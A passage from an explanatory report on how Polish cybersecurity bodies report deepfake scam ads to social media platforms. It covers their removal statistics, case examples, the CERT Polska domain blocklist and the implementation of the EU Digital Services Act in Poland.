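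A useful trial would show a mix of genuine and fraudulent ads to people who had taken a course and to similar people who hadn't, preferably some months after the course. It would need to count the genuine ads people rejected as well as the scams they caught. Otherwise, a course that only taught people to distrust everything would look like a success.

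## What happens when NASK reports fake ads to the platforms?

Between January and November 2024, CERT Polska reported 122 fraudulent ads to Facebook from an ordinary user account. Facebook removed 10, closed 106 reports with the message "We did not remove the ad", and never answered the other six.

CERT Polska ran the test because users had complained that Meta was rejecting their reports. It chose the ads itself and didn't say how many contained deepfakes. Still, its staff identify online fraud for a living, so mistakes on their part could hardly explain a rejection rate of 87%. Meta says it detects more than 99% of fake accounts itself and that users report only a small fraction, but CERT Polska suggests that this fraction may be so small because Meta doesn't handle users' reports carefully.

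Writing to a platform's staff can get a fake ad removed when the standard reporting tool fails. *When automation fails*, an article by the Polish business news site XYZ, describes a fake video its reporters found in January 2026, in which the investor Sebastian Kulczyk seemed to promote an investment platform from XYZ's studio. When the reporters used the "report post" function, Meta's automated system found nothing wrong with the ad. Meta removed it quickly when they wrote to its staff.

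### How OAD reports and counts

OAD has contacts at Meta, X, TikTok and Google. In 2025 it reported 46,511 items to platforms, which removed 12%, moderated 68% and rejected 20%. OAD's own staff published these figures in *Reakcja platform społecznościowych na zgłoszenia w 2025 roku* ("How social media platforms responded to reports in 2025") (Kaczmarczyk, Popadiak and colleagues, 2026).

Some of the items came from OAD's daily monitoring and others from members of the public and institutions. OAD passes on only material that it believes breaks a platform's rules or the law. Its route to the moderators depends on the platform:

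| Platform | How OAD reports | Reports in 2025 | Removed | Moderated | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Special reporting tool that allows appeals; urgent cases also go to a contact person | 9,116 | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| X | Ordinary user report, then a contact person; a legal request form since the third quarter, though deepfakes go by email | 33,834 | 2% | 91% | 7% |
| TikTok | Special reporting tool without appeals; a Polish-speaking contact for important cases | 1,768 | 70% | 3% | 27% |
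| Google (YouTube and Google Ads) | Email to a Polish contact person | 1,624 | 9% | under 1% | 91% |

The remaining 169 reports went to smaller services such as LinkedIn and Telegram.

"Removed" means the platform permanently deleted the content or the whole account. "Moderated" covers a wider range of actions, including warning labels, cuts to part of a video and suspended accounts. OAD also counts a report about an advertiser as moderated if the platform deletes only some of its ads. "Rejected" means the platform refused to act or didn't respond within two weeks.

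None of these categories measures speed, because the platforms don't tell OAD when they dealt with a report. An ad that Facebook deletes after five minutes counts the same as one it deletes after five days, by which time the scammers may have long since finished using it.

### Why the total says little about deepfake ads

X accounts for 30,731 of the 31,638 moderated items, or 97%. Many of these were accounts in bot networks that OAD linked to two influence operations, Undercut and Overload. Undercut portrays Ukraine and aid to Ukraine negatively, while Overload spreads false stories to keep institutions busy checking them. OAD counted such an account as moderated when X suspended it.

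The platforms other than X removed 39% of the reported items, moderated 7% and rejected 54%. The overall rejection rate fell from 61% in the first quarter to 16% in the fourth, mainly because OAD had started reporting thousands of bots, which X was willing to suspend.

OAD's impersonation category is closer to the ads that NASK studies. According to Standerski, OAD reported 3,573 such cases in 2025. The platforms removed 2,226 (62%), moderated 228 (6%) and rejected 1,119 (31%). Impersonation made up only 7.7% of everything OAD reported, so it barely affects the overall percentages.

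Even these figures are only a rough guide to deepfake ads, since they include fake accounts and websites, which may be easier or harder to get removed. The category may also miss some deepfake ads, because OAD treats such ads as both disinformation and impersonation.

The removal rate for impersonation rose from 58% in the first quarter to 75% in the fourth, while the number of reports fell from 1,048 to 447. Nearly all the fourth-quarter reports came from outside OAD rather than from its own monitoring. The higher rate could be a real improvement, but the platforms may also have been judging a different mix of cases.

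According to XYZ, Polish authorities reported more than 9,000 harmful ads to Meta in 2025, and Meta ignored or rejected half of them. The underlying data from OAD show 9,094 reports. Meta removed the ads in 3,607 cases, moderated them in 762, and rejected or did not answer the other 4,725 reports (52%).

That total is almost the same as the 9,116 reports about Facebook, Instagram and Threads in OAD's annual report, which cover content of every kind. XYZ's figure therefore seems to include false stories and manipulated political posts as well as ads. Platforms reject reports about such stories and posts much more often than reports about ads. In the first quarter, for example, they rejected 83% of reports about manipulation and 76% of those about false information, but 38% of those about impersonation.

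The 52% figure covers all kinds of content on Meta's platforms, while the 31% figure covers impersonation on all platforms. OAD hasn't published the rejection rate for deepfake ads on Facebook.

### Two cases from 2025

In the third quarter of 2025, OAD found many Facebook ads that used deepfakes of well-known doctors, most often Professors Krzysztof Simon and Krzysztof Bielecki. The videos followed a script in which a familiar newsreader from TVP, TVN or Polsat announced a scandal involving the doctor. The doctor then appeared in a fake interview, where he accused the medical profession of conspiring with drug companies and presented a miracle cure of his own.

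A link led to a page selling the cure. The bottom of the page had a special offer, supposedly subsidised by the state and available only for a short time, with a form for the buyer's personal details. The attack on other doctors makes the scam more dangerous because viewers who believe it have a reason to ignore a real doctor's warning.

Facebook blocked the ads that OAD reported, but they were hard to find because of how the ad library displayed them and the options Facebook gave the advertisers.

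It can be hard for viewers to identify the ad they are reporting, as the YouTube case from the fourth quarter shows. Video ads used deepfakes of President Karol Nawrocki and the journalist Bogdan Rymanowski to promote a non-existent "national income support programme". Viewers who wanted to report an ad had no direct link to it, so many sent OAD a link to the video it had interrupted or to YouTube's home page.

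OAD's analysts eventually obtained a direct link to one of the ads, and YouTube removed it. They then searched Google's ad library and found no similar ads still running. This is only weak evidence that the campaign had ended, because OAD has found that ads from known advertisers can be missing from the library.

Both cases ended well where OAD managed to identify the ads. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues also say Google responded relatively well to ads impersonating politicians and state institutions, even though it rejected 91% of OAD's reports overall.

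### NASK's complaints and the platforms' replies

Much of OAD's criticism is about the public ad libraries. Google's library, like Meta's, is incomplete and runs 48 to 72 hours late. Ads in Facebook's "Sponsored" section have no link that an analyst can copy, so OAD has to describe them in an email to its contact person and then can't track what happens to the report.

OAD also complains that platforms block single ads but leave the advertiser's account active. In early 2025 Meta deleted individual ads fairly quickly but blocked only a few of the advertisers, and only after OAD took the matter to its contact person. In July, after fake investment ads appeared in the name of the Digital Affairs Ministry, Facebook removed most of the ads and the accounts behind them but left some accounts active. Scammers can easily replace a deleted ad, but closing their account at least forces them to find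 another.

The decisions are also inconsistent. TikTok blocked one account that impersonated Prime Minister Donald Tusk and left another up. Facebook did the same with two accounts that impersonated the lottery Mini Lotto. The platforms rarely give reasons, so OAD can't tell whether moderators saw a relevant difference between the accounts or made a mistake. Meta's tool allows appeals but doesn't show analysts the text of their original report, which makes an appeal harder to write.

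When XYZ put some of these criticisms to Meta, the company's press office disputed that it dismisses or ignores most reports from Polish public institutions. It said Meta first checks whether content breaks its Community Standards and, if not, whether it may break local law. This process could explain why Meta rejected some reports of political disinformation, since OAD says Meta's rules contain no general ban on it. But it doesn't explain well why Meta rejected reports of scam ads, because Meta says it removes content intended to defraud users.

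Meta also said that it had removed more than 134 million scam ads since the start of 2025, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 15 months. Reports of scam ads with celebrities fell by 22% in the first half of 2025. These figures are global, and Meta gave XYZ none for Poland. The number of removals doesn't show how many scam ads Meta missed. Users may be seeing fewer scams, but some may also have stopped reporting them after having several reports rejected.

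Karol Bojke of CERT Polska told XYZ that his team saw no downward trend. In December 2024, CERT Polska had asked Meta to hire Polish-speaking moderators, block accounts that repeatedly publish false content, and remove harmful material more effectively. In March 2025, it said Meta hadn't met most of these demands.

Bartuzi-Trokielewicz saw some improvement in Meta's response times. But she said that platforms had tightened enforcement mainly where they faced outside pressure, and that they tried to keep scam ads out of public search results. Meta denied restricting the visibility of ads in searches and said it removes fraudulent content.

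Google's reply to OAD concerned a different campaign, a series of Israeli government ads about Gaza. OAD asked detailed questions about how Google had classified and targeted the ads. Google answered in general terms that it enforces its advertising rules consistently and impartially and promptly removes ads that break them. That doesn't explain why so many of OAD's reports fail. Under Google's programme for organisations that report misinformation on YouTube, the company also doesn't have to act on their reports.

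### Blocking the websites instead

Poland can make the website behind a Facebook ad harder to reach, though it can't delete the ad itself. When someone clicks a link, their device usually asks a server run by their internet provider for the site's numerical address. Providers that use CERT Polska's Warning List block their customers from reaching the domains on it. CERT Polska recommends that providers update their copy of the list every five minutes.

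The list has grown quickly. CERT Polska used it to block 80,000 domains in 2023, including 32,000 linked to fake investments. In 2025 it added 244,341 domains, and the list blocked about 141 million attempts to visit harmful sites, according to Standerski. CSIRT KNF contributed 41,751 of those domains, more than 96% of them for fake investments. In December 2025, CERT Polska added more than 16,000 domains that advertised fake investment platforms and imitated news sites.

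The growth continued in 2026, with 158,300 new entries between January and July, according to a monthly summary by CERT Polska (2026). A block lasts six months. If the site is still dangerous after that, CERT Polska lists it again as a new entry, so the totals may count some domains more than once.

The 141 million figure counts blocked visits, not people saved from fraud, and one person may try the same link repeatedly. It also includes phishing and other scams that have nothing to do with deepfakes. Still, if even a small fraction of these visits would have ended in a loss, the list has prevented a great deal of harm.

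The blocklist's main weakness is that CERT Polska has to find a site before it can block it. Cloaking makes sites harder to find, and scammers can register a new domain once the old one stops working. A block also comes too late for someone who has already left a phone number for the "consultant" to call. People whose devices use a foreign DNS server or a VPN may bypass the list. The ad also stays on Facebook, where scammers can link it to the next domain.

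CERT Polska has proposed a way for platforms to use the list. A click on an ad often passes through a tracking link before it reaches the advertiser's site. If these links did not forward users to listed domains, and the platform automatically blocked ads leading to those domains, one entry could stop every ad for the same site. Scammers could still use new domains, but each time CERT Polska found one, they would lose the ads as well as the website.

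In 2024 the Polish data protection authority, backed by the courts, also ordered Meta not to display fraudulent ads with images of Rafał Brzoska and his wife, the television presenter Omena Mensah. Such orders can help the people they name, but scammers impersonate hundreds of others.

### The Digital Services Act in Poland

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal content, deal with the reports promptly, and explain their decisions. Each country also needs an authority to supervise the rules, and Poland was late in giving one the necessary powers. At the beginning of December 2026, the act already applied in Poland, but the country had enacted only one of the two laws it had planned for implementing it.

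On 25 September, President Nawrocki signed a law allowing Poland to implement the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). It makes the head of UKE, Poland's telecommunications regulator, the country's digital services coordinator, with the power to penalise platforms, according to Interia Biznes' *Prezydent podpisał ustawę pozwalającą na wdrożenie DSA*. The president had vetoed an earlier version, and his spokesman said the new one was better, according to Winogrodzki (2026) in *Nawrocki podpisał pięć ustaw, jego rzecznik zwrócił uwagę na jedną*.

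The Polish coordinator's power to penalise is of limited use against the companies in NASK's reports. Meta, Google, TikTok and X have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator and the European Commission have the main responsibility for them. The Polish coordinator can pass on complaints and ask for action.

The more practical change for NASK concerns "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports platforms must prioritise. A national coordinator grants this status. Standerski said in July that Polish institutions couldn't yet use the system and called for its urgent introduction. With a coordinator in place, NASK could apply for the status, but platforms would still decide whether to remove the ads it reported.

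In the version Standerski described, the other law would have gone further by letting authorities such as the police and prosecutors order platforms to block illegal content, including online fraud and phishing. They would normally have had seven days to decide, or two in urgent cases. Nawrocki vetoed the law on 13 November, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Prezydent podpisał sześć ustaw, jedną zawetował* (2026).

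The dispute was about free speech more than fraud. Money.pl's *Znów weto. Nawrocki odrzuca ustawę ws. blokowania nielegalnych treści w internecie* (2026) notes that the law also covered hate speech. wPolityce.pl's *Kluczowa decyzja prezydenta! Zawetował tę ustawę* (2026) quotes Nawrocki as saying the law would bring back the "official as censor". He also argued that the state could already protect people online. The ministry, by contrast, had said in July that Poland had little influence over technology companies until it implemented the EU act.

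The veto probably matters less for deepfake ads than either side suggests. Scam ads are so short-lived that even an order that took two days would often have arrived after the ad was gone. Orders would have been more useful against fake accounts and pages that stay up for weeks, including the 1,119 impersonation cases that platforms rejected in 2025.
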